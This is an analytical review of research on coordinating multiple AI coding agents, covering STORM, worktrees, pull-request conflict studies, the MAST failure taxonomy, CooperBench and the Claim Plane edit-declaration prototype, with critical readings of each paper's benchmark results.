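| Arrangement | Mean library score | Share of all tests passed | Total cost | Total running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
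| Single agent | 66.4 | 20.7% | $66 | 6.5 hours |
| Shared workspace with instructions | 65.4 | 24.0% | $185 | 11.6 hours |
| Separate worktrees | 63.8 | 24.6% | $212 | 8.6 hours |
| STORM | 82.5 | 46.2% | $292 | 12.9 hours |

STORM did at least as well as worktrees on 15 of the 16 libraries, so its lead does not depend on one lucky result. It did better than the single agent on seven libraries, equally well on eight and worse on one, but it cost over four times as much and took twice as long.

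The version check may account for less than half of this gain. When Liu and colleagues removed the comments and kept the check, the mean score fell from 82.5 to 70.9. That is 5.5 points above the shared workspace with instructions, the closest comparison for the check alone. The comments apparently contributed more, perhaps because an engineer can learn from them what a colleague intended before it writes anything incompatible.

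The paper's case study also credits STORM with avoiding a merge conflict, but the manager's planning prevented it, not the version check. On the library jinja, engineers in worktrees ran into a conflict around `utils.py` and had to redo part of the work. In the STORM run, the manager gave that file and a closely related one to the same engineer at the start, which a manager could also do with worktrees.

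The results with the other two models are less favourable:

| Model | Single agent | Separate worktrees | STORM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.4 | 63.8 | 82.5 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 75.3 | 57.4 | 70.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.2 | 44.0 | 63.2 |

One library accounts for each of STORM's losses to the single agent. With Qwen, the single agent scored 98.8 on jinja and STORM scored zero. Without jinja, STORM would have been slightly ahead. The paper lists identical cost and running time for jinja under worktrees and under STORM, so one entry may be a copying error.

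With DeepSeek, the decisive library was chardet, which detects text encodings. The problem with chardet is probably real, because it occurred with all three models. The single agent scored 99.7 with each model, while STORM scored 22.1 with Claude, 38.8 with Qwen and 1.3 with DeepSeek. Liu and colleagues suggest that one agent working on the whole library does better in such cases. STORM still passed a larger share of all tests than the single agent with every model, including 61.4% against 34.0% with Qwen and 32.3% against 26.8% with DeepSeek.

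The paper gives a higher score, 87.6, for a combination of STORM and a single agent with Claude. According to its appendix, this score counts a test as passed if either version of the library passed it. No single version of the code achieved that score, so a user would still have to merge the two.

On PaperBench with Claude, STORM scored 74.1, worktrees 72.7 and the single agent 68.7. STORM's lead over worktrees comes from one of the 20 papers, on which STORM scored 95.6 and worktrees 46.7. On the other 19, worktrees averaged about a point higher.

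### Why the two papers disagree about worktrees

With Claude on Commit0-Lite, worktrees scored 6.0 points higher than a single agent in the CAID experiment and 2.6 points lower in the STORM experiment. Liu and colleagues, who ran the STORM experiment, modelled their worktree arrangement on CAID and used the same agent software, OpenHands. The nominal budgets were also the same: 100 steps for a single agent, 50 for the manager and 80 for each of four engineers, with two rounds of work.

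The main difference is the model. Between Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, the single agent's score rose by 13.3 points, but the worktree score rose by only 4.7. The newer single agent also ran for about 24 minutes per library instead of 12, under the same step limit. A team has less to gain over a stronger single agent, and falls further behind it when the task is badly divided.

Two libraries, chardet and pyjwt, produced most of the change:

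| Library | Single agent, Sonnet 4.5 | Worktrees, Sonnet 4.5 | Single agent, Sonnet 4.6 | Worktrees, Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chardet | 6.4 | 2.4 | 99.7 | 0.3 |
| pyjwt | 61.0 | 62.2 | 100.0 | 5.8 |

On the remaining 14 libraries, worktrees outscored the single agent in both papers, by about 7 points with Sonnet 4.5 and 11 with Sonnet 4.6. These figures overstate the value of worktrees because they leave out bad results after the fact, but they show that the overall deficit came from two collapses rather than from slightly worse work everywhere. Scores so close to zero suggest a basic failure, such as a module that doesn't load or finished work that never reached the main branch.

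Chance may also contribute to the difference. Geng and Neubig describe two runs of CAID on the library minitorch that scored 8.7 and 34.3, depending on which files the manager assigned. A difference that large on one library changes the average over 16 libraries by 1.6 points. Liu and colleagues report only one score per library and arrangement, so a gap of 2.6 points is weak evidence that one arrangement is better.

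A difference in reviewing probably doesn't explain the disagreement. In Geng and Neubig's main runs, engineers checked their own work, while in the later experiment the manager reviewed it and could send a failed task back once. When Geng and Neubig tested manager review on eight libraries, the pass rate rose from 55.1% to 60.2%, although the runs took 64% longer. Manager review should therefore have helped worktrees in the second paper.

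Both papers found that Claude agents in separate worktrees scored higher on PaperBench than a single Claude agent. The absolute scores aren't comparable between papers, because GPT-5 mini graded the work in one and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the other. The result also varies by model. In the second paper, worktrees raised Qwen's score by 3.9 points and lowered DeepSeek's by 7.1.

The papers also differ on larger teams. CAID did better on Commit0-Lite with four engineers than with eight. On the simpy library, its score fell from 92.1 to 44.3 because the manager, needing work for eight engineers, gave several of them functions in the same file. STORM's mean score rose from 71.3 with up to two engineers to 87.1 with up to eight, while the cost rose from $199 to $429. Overlap among the tasks its managers created also grew, from 22% of first-round tasks with up to four engineers to 35% with up to eight.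 Write-time checks may handle this overlap better than merges, but the two scaling tests used different models.

### What instructions can and cannot do

Telling agents to stay out of each other's files is easy, but it made little difference in either paper. Agents sharing a workspace under such instructions scored 3 points higher than a single agent on Commit0-Lite in the first experiment and 1 point lower in the second. On PaperBench they scored 1.7 points lower. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026) describes instructions as advisory, in contrast to permission rules, sandboxes and operating-system isolation, which software enforces.

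STORM also tells engineers to edit only the functions assigned to them, but nearly all the failed STORM runs included accepted writes outside the assigned files. Although the paper doesn't establish that these writes caused the failures, they show that instructions don't reliably keep agents within their assigned files. In Muku's much smaller test, however, all five agents stayed out of a forbidden file.

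The version check only rejects writes based on an outdated copy, so an engineer that has just read a colleague's file can change it without authorisation. To prevent this, the software would need a record of which agents may edit what, for instance from edits the agents declare in advance.

### Writes through the shell

STORM does not control writes made through the shell, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. It detects these writes only afterwards, by comparing the files. If the command overwrote another agent's change, that change is lost unless a copy remains in Git or elsewhere. Only the manager commits in STORM, so the engineers' recent work may not be in Git yet.

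Code formatters can cause this too, because they rewrite every file they are given. STORM does not make shell commands wait for each other, so two agents can run formatters on the same files at once.

Worktrees handle this case better. A formatter that runs in one worktree changes only that agent's copy, unless the command names a path outside it, and any overlap with other agents' work appears at the merge. Tests are also more stable in worktrees, because in a shared workspace one agent's unfinished edit can make every agent's tests fail. STORM instructs its engineer agents to report failures in each other's code and move on.

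Developers could close the gap by making the shared files read-only for the shell, so that only the editing tool can change them. But tests, formatters and installers often have to write files, so each agent would need a private copy to run them in and a way to check the results before bringing them back into the shared workspace.

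## How often agents collide: pull requests and failure records

Researchers chose the tasks and the number of agents in the worktree experiments, whereas GitHub's public record shows how often agents' branches conflict in ordinary use. Coding agents usually submit their work there as *pull requests*, which are proposals to merge one branch into another, normally the project's main branch. Two 2026 studies replayed such merges and counted the conflicts Git reported. Both used AIDev, a dataset of pull requests by five agents: OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code.

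### Conflicts with the target branch

Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *AgenticFlict*, tested pull requests against their base, the branch they were meant to join. They started with 932,791 pull requests and kept the 142,652 unmerged ones, because a merged pull request no longer shows the conflicts its author resolved before the merge. They replayed 107,026 of these merges, and 29,609 (27.67%) ended in a conflict.

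This rate doesn't apply to agents' pull requests in general. The known conflicts make up about 3% of the full dataset, and nobody knows how many of the merged pull requests had conflicts earlier. The researchers used the current base branch for pull requests that were still open, so an abandoned one may have had months to fall behind. An agent's pull request may also conflict with a change made by a person. Conflicts seldom seem to cause rejections. In an earlier study that Ogenrwot and Businge cite, conflicts accounted for only about 1.1% of rejected agent pull requests.

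Larger changes conflict more often. The conflict rate was 9.9% among the smallest pull requests, which typically changed two lines, and 32% to 33% among those that changed roughly 50 to 200 lines. The rate also varied by agent, from 15.2% for Copilot to 31.8% for Codex. Since Codex wrote 69% of the tested pull requests, the overall figure mostly reflects how people used Codex.

### Conflicts between two open pull requests

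Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026), in *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, asked whether two agents' pull requests conflict with each other. They used a subset of AIDev containing 33,596 pull requests in 2,807 repositories from December 2024 to July 2025. They counted two pull requests as overlapping if they were open at the same time in the same repository. By this definition, 79.4% of the pull requests overlapped with at least one other, and 40.2% of the repositories had an overlapping pair.

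Two pull requests can overlap without their agents writing at the same moment, because a pull request stays open while it waits for review. The paper also reports 95.0% for a seven-day window. That window extends each pull request by seven days at both ends, so it can pair two that were open up to two weeks apart.

The ten busiest repositories contained 91.4% of all pairs. To keep them from dominating the result, Xu and colleagues took only one pair from each repository. They took pairs by different agents from all 122 repositories where such pull requests overlapped, and pairs by the same agent from 625 other repositories. They counted two pull requests as being by the same agent if both came from the same product, such as Codex. For each pair, they fetched the latest commit of both branches and ran a three-way merge. They could not test 31 pairs, mostly because someone had deleted a branch.

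| Pair written by | Repositories sampled | Merges replayed | Conflicts | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the same agent | 625 | 601 | 119 | 19.8% | 16.8% to 23.2% |
| different agents | 122 | 115 | 48 | 41.7% | 33.1% to 50.9% |

Five open pull requests form ten pairs, so at a rate of 20% per pair, about two pairs would conflict. But the sample gives every repository the same weight, so the rate across all pairs could be quite different if the ten busiest repositories are unusual.

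It is also unclear whether agents conflict more than people do, because neither study tested pull requests written by humans. An older study of 2,731 Java projects, which Ogenrwot and Businge cite, found that nearly 20% of merges needed manual work, but it looked at merges that developers had actually carried out.

### Other explanations for the gap

The gap between the conflict rates for same-agent pairs (19.8%) and mixed pairs (41.7%) is unlikely to be due to chance. It is 21.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 12 to 32. The untested pairs can't explain it either. If all 24 untested same-agent pairs had conflicted and all 7 untested mixed pairs had merged cleanly, the rates would still be 22.9% and 39.3%.

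A more serious problem is that the two rates come from different projects, because each repository contributed only one pair. A project that uses several agents may be busier, or have more files that every task touches, so its same-agent pairs might conflict just as often as its pairs from different agents. Xu and colleagues did not adjust for such differences. A fairer test would replay a same-agent pair from each of the 122 mixed repositories, where one exists, and compare the two rates within each project.

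Mixed pairs may also conflict more because their changes are larger, but the study doesn't compare sizes between the two groups. How often Codex appears in the mixed pairs is a less convincing explanation. Three combinations, all involving Codex, account for 78% of the overlapping mixed pairs, and Codex had the highest conflict rate in the other study. But a same-agent Codex pair contains two Codex pull requests, so if Codex tends to cause conflicts, it should raise the same-agent rate too.

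Developers sometimes give one task to two agents and keep the better result. Those pull requests would often change the same lines or create the same file, but a conflict between them would do no harm because the developer plans to merge only one. Of the conflicts Git reported, 15.1% involved a file that both sides had added, and 26.8% involved a file that one side had changed and the other had deleted. Xu and colleagues read these as signs of agents working without coordination, but rival attempts at one task would look the same. The paper doesn't break these figures down by type of pull request pair.

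The replay method can also attribute a conflict to the wrong pair. Suppose agent A starts from commit X, and agent B starts later, after the main branch has moved on to Y. The last common commit of the two branches is X, so the merge compares A's work with everything on B's branch since X, including other people's changes between X and Y. A's work may conflict only with those earlier changes and not with B's. Mixed pairs would be more prone to this if their start dates were further apart, for instance in a project that had switched from one agent to another and left old pull requests open. Conflicting pairs had 9.9 conflicted files on average, compared with 4.4 per conflicting pull request in the other study, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

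The finding that pairs by different agents conflicted about twice as often is therefore reliable for this sample, but it isn't good evidence that using two different agents causes the extra conflicts.

### Collisions that leave no record

A reported merge conflict is a collision that Git detected before anyone lost work. The more dangerous collisions don't appear in these counts. If two agents share a working directory and one overwrites the other's function, the pull request contains only the surviving text. If an agent resolves a conflict by discarding the other side's changes, the result is an ordinary commit.

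Semantic conflicts are missing too. In the pair study, 549 of the 716 merges finished without a reported conflict, and nobody built or tested the merged code. A merge that left a call to a renamed function would be among those 549. Xu and colleagues point this out and describe their rates as a conservative lower bound on the total damage from uncoordinated work. The rates are a lower bound on how many pairs have some kind of conflict, but not necessarily on the damage, because some reported conflicts are trivial and others involve a pull request that nobody intended to merge.

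A higher conflict count can mean that agents' work is better protected. When a team moves its agents from a shared directory to separate worktrees, overwrites that used to be silent become reported conflicts, so the count rises even though the agents lose less work. To measure lost updates directly, researchers would need a log of what each agent had read before it wrote, which pull requests don't contain.

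### The case for calling them concurrency failures

The worst collisions leave no record of their own, so they may be hidden in records of other failures. Yang and colleagues argue this in a 2026 position paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) about failures that researchers often attribute to poor communication or coordination.

Their examples go beyond shared files. In one, agent A broadcasts a plan and agent B sends a correction, but agent C starts on the original plan before the correction arrives. In another, Minecraft agents act on a message about the game world that another agent's action has already made untrue. The authors treat an agent's mailbox as shared state because other agents can write to it, so an agent that acts before reading a new message has made a stale read.

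The broad definition has some merit. In the example of the late correction, the outcome depends on timing, and better wording wouldn't help because every message is clear and every agent behaves sensibly. But serializability wouldn't prevent the failure either, just as it didn't rule out the outdated answer about free shipping. The agents need a rule about order, for example that nobody starts until the plan is approved.

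To show that such failures are common, Yang and colleagues rely largely on two sources. One is Silo-Bench, a benchmark for coordination among agents that shares several authors with the position paper. In Silo-Bench, 37.2% of failures were premature submissions and 29.9% were failures to reach consensus. Yang and colleagues attribute the premature submissions to a lack of synchronization barriers and the consensus failures to conflicting states. A barrier makes every agent wait until the others have reached the same point, so it could stop an agent from answering too early, but it wouldn't help one that has received everything it needs and draws the wrong conclusion.

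The other source is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy. The position paper attributes MAST's "inter-agent misalignment" category, which accounts for 36.9% of failures, to "stale reads, inconsistent state".

### What MAST counted

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) built this taxonomy in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* from the records of seven multi-agent systems working on more than 200 tasks. Six human experts helped annotate the records. In the first round of testing, their agreement was 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. After they revised the definitions, it was 0.92 and 0.84 in two further rounds. A language model then labelled the remaining records.

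The paper's percentages for its three categories add up to 100, so 36.94% is a share of the recorded failures and not of the tasks. The individual figures fit a total of 601 failures, with 222 of them in this category. It has six modes:

| Failure mode | Share of all failures | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning-action mismatch | 13.98% | acts differently from what its own reasoning called for |
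| Failure to ask for clarification | 11.65% | goes ahead on unclear or incomplete information |
| Task derailment | 7.15% | drifts away from the task |
| Conversation reset | 2.33% | restarts a dialogue without reason and loses progress |
| Information withholding | 1.66% | keeps back something another agent needs |
| Ignored input | 0.17% | disregards what another agent has told it |

None of the six definitions mentions simultaneous access to shared state. The most common mode is nearly the opposite of a stale read, because the agent's premises may be current but it acts against its own reasoning.

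Stale information may have caused some of the failures in the last three modes. If it caused all of them, it would account for 4.2% of all failures, or about a ninth of the category. That assumption is generous. In the paper's example of information withholding, an agent that handles a phone app doesn't tell its supervisor what kind of username the login requires, the supervisor doesn't ask, and the logins keep failing. A lock or version check wouldn't have helped, because the missing fact was never written anywhere the supervisor could read it.

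Many of these systems also gave their agents little opportunity to collide. In ChatDev, one of the seven, two agents at a time discuss one phase of a software project, and the next phase begins when they finish. Yang and colleagues still cite ChatDev in their example of a stale read.

### Relabelling and what would settle the question

An obvious objection to the position paper is that it gives planning and communication errors a new name. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) does relabel errors in this way. It calls MAST's information-withholding mode "state desynchronization" and applies the term to agents that interpreted the same question differently. Agents can disagree in this way even when nothing has changed since any of them read the question.

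Other work supports the view that poor communication is the problem. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) grouped descriptions of failed teamwork by theme. In 109 of them, agents moved without confirming the layout of a puzzle, and in 64 they stated wrong counts without checking. These agents would have needed to ask a question even if they had taken turns.

The position paper can still be defended, because MAST's labels may describe symptoms. The annotators had no label for a stale read, and a transcript often won't show that another agent changed a file between one agent's read and its next action. An agent working from an old plan might appear to have drifted from the task. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes MAST as based on systems with a common orchestrator and workspace, so the agents did share state. The exact share of failures under each label may also be uncertain,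 because a language model assigned many of the labels. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that language models acting as judges can disagree about the detailed cause of a failure even when they see the same material.

This reply shows that MAST can't rule out hidden concurrency failures, but the 36.9% isn't evidence for them, because the study didn't record when agents read shared state or when others changed it. *ToMAS* (2026) searched the same category of MAST's data for a narrower set of failures, those that depend on what an agent knows about its partner's state. It ended up with only 39 clean test items from a pool that included 217 MetaGPT runs alone. The filtering also removed unsuitable cases, so this is not an estimate of how common such failures are.

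The rest of the position paper's evidence is mixed. CAID scored higher on PaperBench with worktrees than with a shared workspace, which is relevant because it compares two ways of sharing files. The paper also reports that removing the task graph from CodeR, a coding system, cut the share of problems it solved from 22% to 10%. But a task graph is also a plan, so this result doesn't show whether bad planning or bad timing caused the drop. The paper reports that MegaAgent took 800 seconds with parallel groups and 4,505 without them, but this measures speed, not correctness.

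Yang and colleagues limit their claim to systems in which agents share mutable state while they generate, and they describe their mapping of failures to anomalies as conceptual. They also concede that current tools make it "prohibitively difficult" to tell a race condition from a coordination problem or a model error. To address this, they propose a benchmark that varies how much agents compete for the same resources. Having the same agents take turns on the same tasks would test whether concurrency is the main cause of failure on those tasks, as the position paper argues. If it is, most of the failures should disappear.

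## Claim Plane makes agents declare their edits before writing

STORM compares file versions when an agent tries to write, and Git looks for conflicts when someone merges finished branches. By then an agent may have spent many minutes on work it has to redo. *Claim Plane* (Nikolaev, 2026) describes a prototype that checks earlier. Each agent declares its planned edits, and software decides before any writing starts whether two agents may work at the same time. Nikolaev tested the prototype on tasks from CooperBench, a benchmark for pairs of coding agents, and compared agents working simultaneously with agents taking turns on the same tasks.

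### CooperBench and the cost of working in pairs

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 652 tasks built from 12 open-source libraries. In each task, two agents must add different features to the same version of a library. The features are small, averaging 52 changed lines. The researchers wrote joint solutions to confirm that the features can coexist, but in 77.3% of the tasks the separate reference solutions conflict.

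Each agent sees only its own feature, works in its own copy of the code, and can message its partner at any time. When both have finished, a program merges their changes and tries to resolve trivial conflicts. The pair succeeds only if the merged code passes the tests for both features. For comparison, a single agent builds both features.

| Model | Tasks solved by one agent | Tasks solved by two agents | Drop |
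|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 315 (48%) | 183 (28%) | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 307 (47%) | 168 (26%) | 45% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 236 (36%) | 91 (14%) | 61% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 141 (22%) | 87 (13%) | 38% |
| Qwen3-30B | 41 (6%) | 30 (5%) | 27% |

The percentages follow from the paper's counts. Khatua and colleagues put the loss at 30% on average in their abstract, and at 41% in an appendix that adjusts for task difficulty.

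Messages between the agents reduced merge conflicts but did not raise the success rate. GPT-5 pairs solved 27.9% of the tasks with or without messages. The agents often agreed on where to edit but not on what the code should do. In one task from the template library Jinja, both had to add a parameter to the same function. They exchanged ten messages and settled on lines 1161 to 1230. One agent then reported the wrong default value for a parameter, and neither noticed the error.

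Even a clear warning could fail to prevent a lost update. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) describes how one agent told its partner not to add a definition because it would cause a conflict, but the partner added its own version anyway. According to Khatua and colleagues, the merged code kept the partner's incorrect version, and the tests failed.

Dividing the work doesn't have to lower the success rate this much. In the version of the paper for an October 2026 conference, Khatua and colleagues report that pairs of human developers solved nine out of ten tasks under the same constraints, while agents solved three out of ten.

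Newer models have narrowed the gap. In May 2026 the benchmark's website, CooperBench (2026), published results for GPT-5.5. A single agent solved 56% of the tasks, two agents with a shared Git repository solved 51%, and a team in which one agent led and merged both features solved 61%. Merging was still the weak point. In 72% of the failures by pairs without a leader, no test could run, mostly because the combined code did not apply or load. In 32% of all such pairs, the agents had pulled each other's work until both submitted the same code, with one feature missing.

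The benchmark itself may have faults. *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) excluded 183 of its tasks as broken. If those tasks are impossible to pass, no system can score above 72% on the full set, and the earlier scores understate what agents can do. The paper's system, also called Relic, turns the agents' recurring problems into rules enforced by software. It solved 371 of the remaining 469 tasks (79.1%). On 47 tasks with the same model, a pair using Relic solved 28 and a single agent solved 26, whereas the benchmark's ordinary pairs did worse than the single agent.

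### What a declaration contains and how the check works

Nikolaev calls the declaration a ChangeIntent. A person, a language model or another tool can write it. It names the *base commit*, the exact version of the repository the agent starts from, and lists the files or parts of files the agent plans to change. It can also list what the work depends on and which tests it must pass. It includes a lease that shows whether the agent is still active.

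Every planned edit is either *committed*, meaning that the agent will certainly need it, or *contingent*, meaning that it might. A certain edit reserves its lines immediately, while a possible one reserves nothing. Suppose that agents A and B have to change two functions in `utils.py`:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Base commit | X | X |
| Certain edits | lines 40–60, `parse_config` | lines 90–110, `validate_input` |
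| Possible edits | lines 1–8, the imports | lines 1–8, the imports |

The process then runs as follows:

1. A registry of active declarations receives A's. Nothing else is active, so the software admits it.
2. The software compares B's declaration with A's. Their certain edits don't overlap, so both agents may work at once, provided that they stay within their lines.
3. A finds that it has to change the import on line 5. The software adds that line to A's certain edits and repeats the check against all active declarations. B has not reserved the line, so A gets it.
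4. B wants to change the same line. This time the check finds A's reservation. The software refuses the request and leaves B's declaration as it was.
5. B tries to change line 200, which its declaration doesn't mention at all. The software blocks the edit.

With Γ as the set of active declarations, the rule for admitting a new declaration I is

admit I only if I is compatible with every J in Γ, and the dependencies among all of them contain no cycle

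The second condition rules out cases where two agents each need the other to finish first. The software makes the comparison and updates the registry in one transaction, because otherwise two agents could both receive the same lines. If it can't confirm that two overlapping edits are compatible, it makes the agents work in turn or sends a declaration back for replanning.

Line numbers shift as agents work, so the software always converts them to the matching line numbers in the base commit. If B has inserted 20 lines at the top of its copy, its current line 110 counts as line 90.

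Declarations also create a record of which agent may edit what, which STORM lacks. Claim Plane would therefore block an undeclared edit to another agent's function, even if the agent making the edit had just read that function.

Declared dependencies can help with semantic conflicts. Suppose B is adding a call to `parse_config` in `report.py` and has declared that it relies on that function. If A renames the function, the software marks B's work as stale, along with any work that relies on B's, until somebody revises the declaration. If B didn't declare the dependency, the two agents appear to be working on unrelated files, and the rename can break the program just as it would after a clean Git merge.

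*ATM* (Huang, 2026) describes the system that Nikolaev considers closest to Claim Plane. It also compares regions within a file before any agent writes, then checks a hash, a fingerprint of the file's contents, to detect changes since the agent planned its edit. A separate program called the steward applies the approved changes, so the agents never write to the shared files themselves. Like Claim Plane, ATM could let A and B change their two functions in parallel, whereas STORM would make one of them retry because both functions are in the same file. Huang's benchmark has only 20 distinct scenarios, and Huang presents the results as evidence that the method is feasible, not that it is better than the alternatives.

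### How Claim Plane refuses a replaced writer

A declaration does not stop an agent that stalls and then resumes after another agent has taken over. To handle this case, Claim Plane routes the agents' file operations through a *broker*, a trusted program that carries them out. It combines three protections for each working copy.

Suppose A stalls on work item W-311 and B takes over in the same worktree. The registry grants only one writer lease at a time, so B can start only after A's lease has ended. B's lease has a higher fencing token, and the broker validates both the token and the lease at every write. When A wakes and tries to write, the broker refuses because A no longer holds the current lease. This works even if B hasn't written anything yet, when a check against earlier writes would fail to stop A.

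Claim Plane also takes an operating-system lock in the directory that all worktrees of a repository share, so that a second copy of Claim Plane cannot govern the same worktree. The registry is a database file on one machine, and without the lock, someone could start a second copy with its own database. Both copies could then grant a lease for the same worktree, a failure known as split brain.

Ordinary files don't check tokens, so the protection depends on the broker. A broker that paused between checking the token and writing the file would resemble Kleppmann's paused client. The operating-system lock may cover this case too, because a paused process normally keeps such a lock until it exits, which would prevent a second copy of Claim Plane from taking over. Nikolaev doesn't discuss this timing.

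If A changes the file with a direct shell command, the broker can't block the write, and A may overwrite B's work. Claim Plane can only detect the change afterwards. The broker records an identifier for the whole set of files after each operation and compares it with the actual files before the next one. If they differ, it rejects further requests and the finished work cannot enter the project. This keeps the damage from spreading unnoticed, but B also has to stop, and the text that A overwrote may be gone. The comparison leaves out files that Git ignores and can't cover a database or anything else outside the repository.

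A sandbox can block direct writes, but the prototype's strict sandboxing requires Linux. If a coding tool offers no way to intercept its edits, Claim Plane can only inspect the changes later and refuse to merge them. The lease and the lock also work on only one machine, so agents on several machines would need a shared registry.

Nikolaev gives an informal proof that the system accepts no edit outside an agent's current declaration. The proof assumes that every write goes through the broker and that the lock and tokens work as designed. Neither of Nikolaev's evaluations includes a stale agent, so they don't show how well the fencing works in practice.

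### Fixed declarations worked by making agents take turns

Nikolaev first tried four arrangements on six CooperBench pairs. Two agents worked at once without any check in the parallel arrangement and always took turns in the serial one. In the other two, Claim Plane either treated every listed edit as certain (fixed declarations) or distinguished certain edits from possible ones (flexible declarations). Six pairs passed with fixed declarations and four with the serial arrangement. Both arrangements made the agents take turns every time, so the difference is probably chance, and Nikolaev treats the test only as a check that the mechanisms run.

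The larger study, Nikolaev's second *Claim Plane* paper (August 2026), used 30 pairs of features from three Python projects. CooperBench labels 15 pairs conflicting and 15 clean. DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote one declaration for each of the 60 features, and Nikolaev reused these declarations throughout. The smaller DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote the code. Each pair ran under all four arrangements with three random seeds, for a total of 360 runs. A pair passed only if both features passed their own tests and the combined code also passed.

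| Arrangement | Pairs passed | Conflicting pairs passed | Clean pairs passed | Runs in which agents took turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel | 21 of 90 (23.3%) | 3 of 45 | 18 of 45 | 0% |
| Fixed declarations | 45 of 90 (50.0%) | 27 of 45 | 18 of 45 | 96.7% |
| Flexible declarations | 20 of 90 (22.2%) | 15 of 45 | 5 of 45 | 40.0% |
| Always serial | 45 of 90 (50.0%) | 27 of 45 | 18 of 45 | 100% |

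Fixed declarations more than doubled the success rate of parallel work, but they did so by making the agents take turns in 87 of 90 runs. That included 42 of the 45 runs on clean pairs, where taking turns brought no gain. Always running the agents in turn would have given the same success rate without declarations, at much lower cost. By Nikolaev's accounting, a run cost about 9 cents with fixed declarations and 2.5 cents without, mainly because a stronger model wrote the declarations.

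The gain of 26.7 percentage points over parallel work has a 95% interval of 9.6 to 60.0. The interval is wide because the 30 pairs come from only seven underlying tasks, and the three seeds repeat the same pairs. One researcher designed the system and ran the study, with one model for planning and one for coding, so others need to replicate the study.

Yang, Li and colleagues argue that many failures of multi-agent systems are really concurrency failures. When agents took turns instead of working in parallel, failures fell from 42 to 18 on pairs of conflicting features but stayed at 27 on clean pairs. Concurrency thus seems to explain more than half of the failures on conflicting pairs, but none of the excess on clean pairs. Taking turns also lets the second agent read the first one's finished code, so some of the gain may come from better information.

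The study couldn't measure how much time parallel work saves because it ran the model calls one after another. Nikolaev estimated that with simultaneous calls, runs would have taken 134 seconds for parallel work, 181 for serial work and 188 for fixed declarations. At those speeds and success rates, parallel work takes about 575 seconds for each pair that passes, compared with about 363 for serial work. Even a perfect check that never made agents wait unnecessarily could save only about a quarter of the serial time on such pairs.

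The parallel arrangement is also a weak baseline because it had no agent to merge the two features and repair conflicts, as CAID's engineers do. The lead agent in CooperBench's May results did this job and beat a single agent, although with a stronger model. The study therefore doesn't show whether preventing overlap works better than letting agents overlap and repairing the result.

### Why the right files were not enough

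Flexible declarations made agents take turns in 30 of the 45 runs on conflicting pairs and in only 6 of the 45 runs on clean pairs. But Claim Plane stopped 46 of the 90 runs because an agent tried an edit that its declaration didn't cover. In 45 of those 46 runs, the declaration named the file but not the lines.

The planner had to predict line ranges before anyone had written the code. It could usually tell which file a feature belonged in, but changing one function often requires other edits in the same file, such as adding an import or changing a helper function. An agent may discover these only while coding. More than half of the stops (28) occurred in a single file of the command-line library Click.

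Slightly wider ranges would not have solved the problem, because only 15 of the 45 edits were within ten lines of a declared range. Nikolaev also argues against widening ranges automatically, because that would give an agent permission that nobody had checked. Declaring whole files would cover nearly all the edits, but then agents working in the same file would have to take turns, much as they did with fixed declarations.

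The planner's task may be harder in practice, because Nikolaev gave the agents a starting context based on where the reference solutions made their changes, and ordinary projects don't have reference solutions. Some of the stops may also come from errors in converting line numbers back to the base commit.

Many of the stops prevented no collision, since sixteen occurred in runs where the agents were already taking turns. Of the 44 runs that Claim Plane did not stop, 20 (45%) passed, close to the 50% pass rate for serial work. This suggests that the stops caused most of the shortfall, although the runs that were not stopped may have been easier.

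The flexible version had a procedure for edits the planner had listed as possible, and it granted 38 such requests. It had no procedure for an edit the planner had missed, so the run ended. Nikolaev proposes having the software classify a missed edit, repeat the check, and then allow the edit, delay it, or send the work back for replanning.

That would rescue runs in which no other agent needs the lines, but two agents that each need lines the other has reserved would deadlock, as under two-phase locking. The study doesn't show how often this would happen, because Claim Plane never refused a request over another agent's reservation.

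## Two agents repair and extend one Kubernetes cluster

Agents usually can't copy and merge a running Kubernetes cluster as they can a set of files, so each change takes effect immediately. Lyu and colleagues designed CoAgent for such systems. Their main example is a measured run in which two agents changed different objects and both reported success, but the cluster still had a fault that neither agent would have left if it had worked alone.

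### How the test copy kept the bad image

Kubernetes runs each service from a *deployment*, a record of which program to run and how many copies to start. The program comes packaged as an *image*. In the example, a faulty update had put a bad image on three deployments, including one called geo. Agent A had to find every affected deployment and restore the correct image. This task came from AIOpsLab, a Microsoft Research benchmark for agents that operate cloud systems.

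Agent B had to prepare a *canary* for geo, a test copy that later receives a small share of the live traffic. This meant reading geo's current image and creating a new deployment, geo-canary, with the same image.

| Seconds | Agent A | Agent B | Image on geo | Image on the canary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | lists the deployments and finds three to repair | | bad | no canary yet |
| 4.5 | | reads geo's image | bad | no canary yet |
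| 6.1 | | creates the canary with the image it read | bad | bad |
| 8.2 | repairs the three deployments | | good | bad |

The canary had no running copies at first, so the fault triggered no alarm. It would have appeared only when the next release sent users to the canary.

This result could not have occurred if the agents had run one after the other. If A had finished before B started, B would have copied the good image. If B had finished first, A would have found four bad deployments and repaired the canary too.

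The conflicts form a cycle, with an arrow from A to B because A listed the deployments before B added one, and an arrow from B to A because B read geo's image before A changed it. This is write skew in which one of the reads is a list.

Giving each agent its own objects would not have helped, because A changed only existing deployments and B only added a new one. A version check on each object written would have passed for the same reason. Even a rule that a canary must match its original would have accepted B's write, because the two images matched at 6.1 seconds. They stopped matching when A repaired geo. STORM's check of the whole read set could have rejected that repair only if it treated the list of deployments as an item with its own version.

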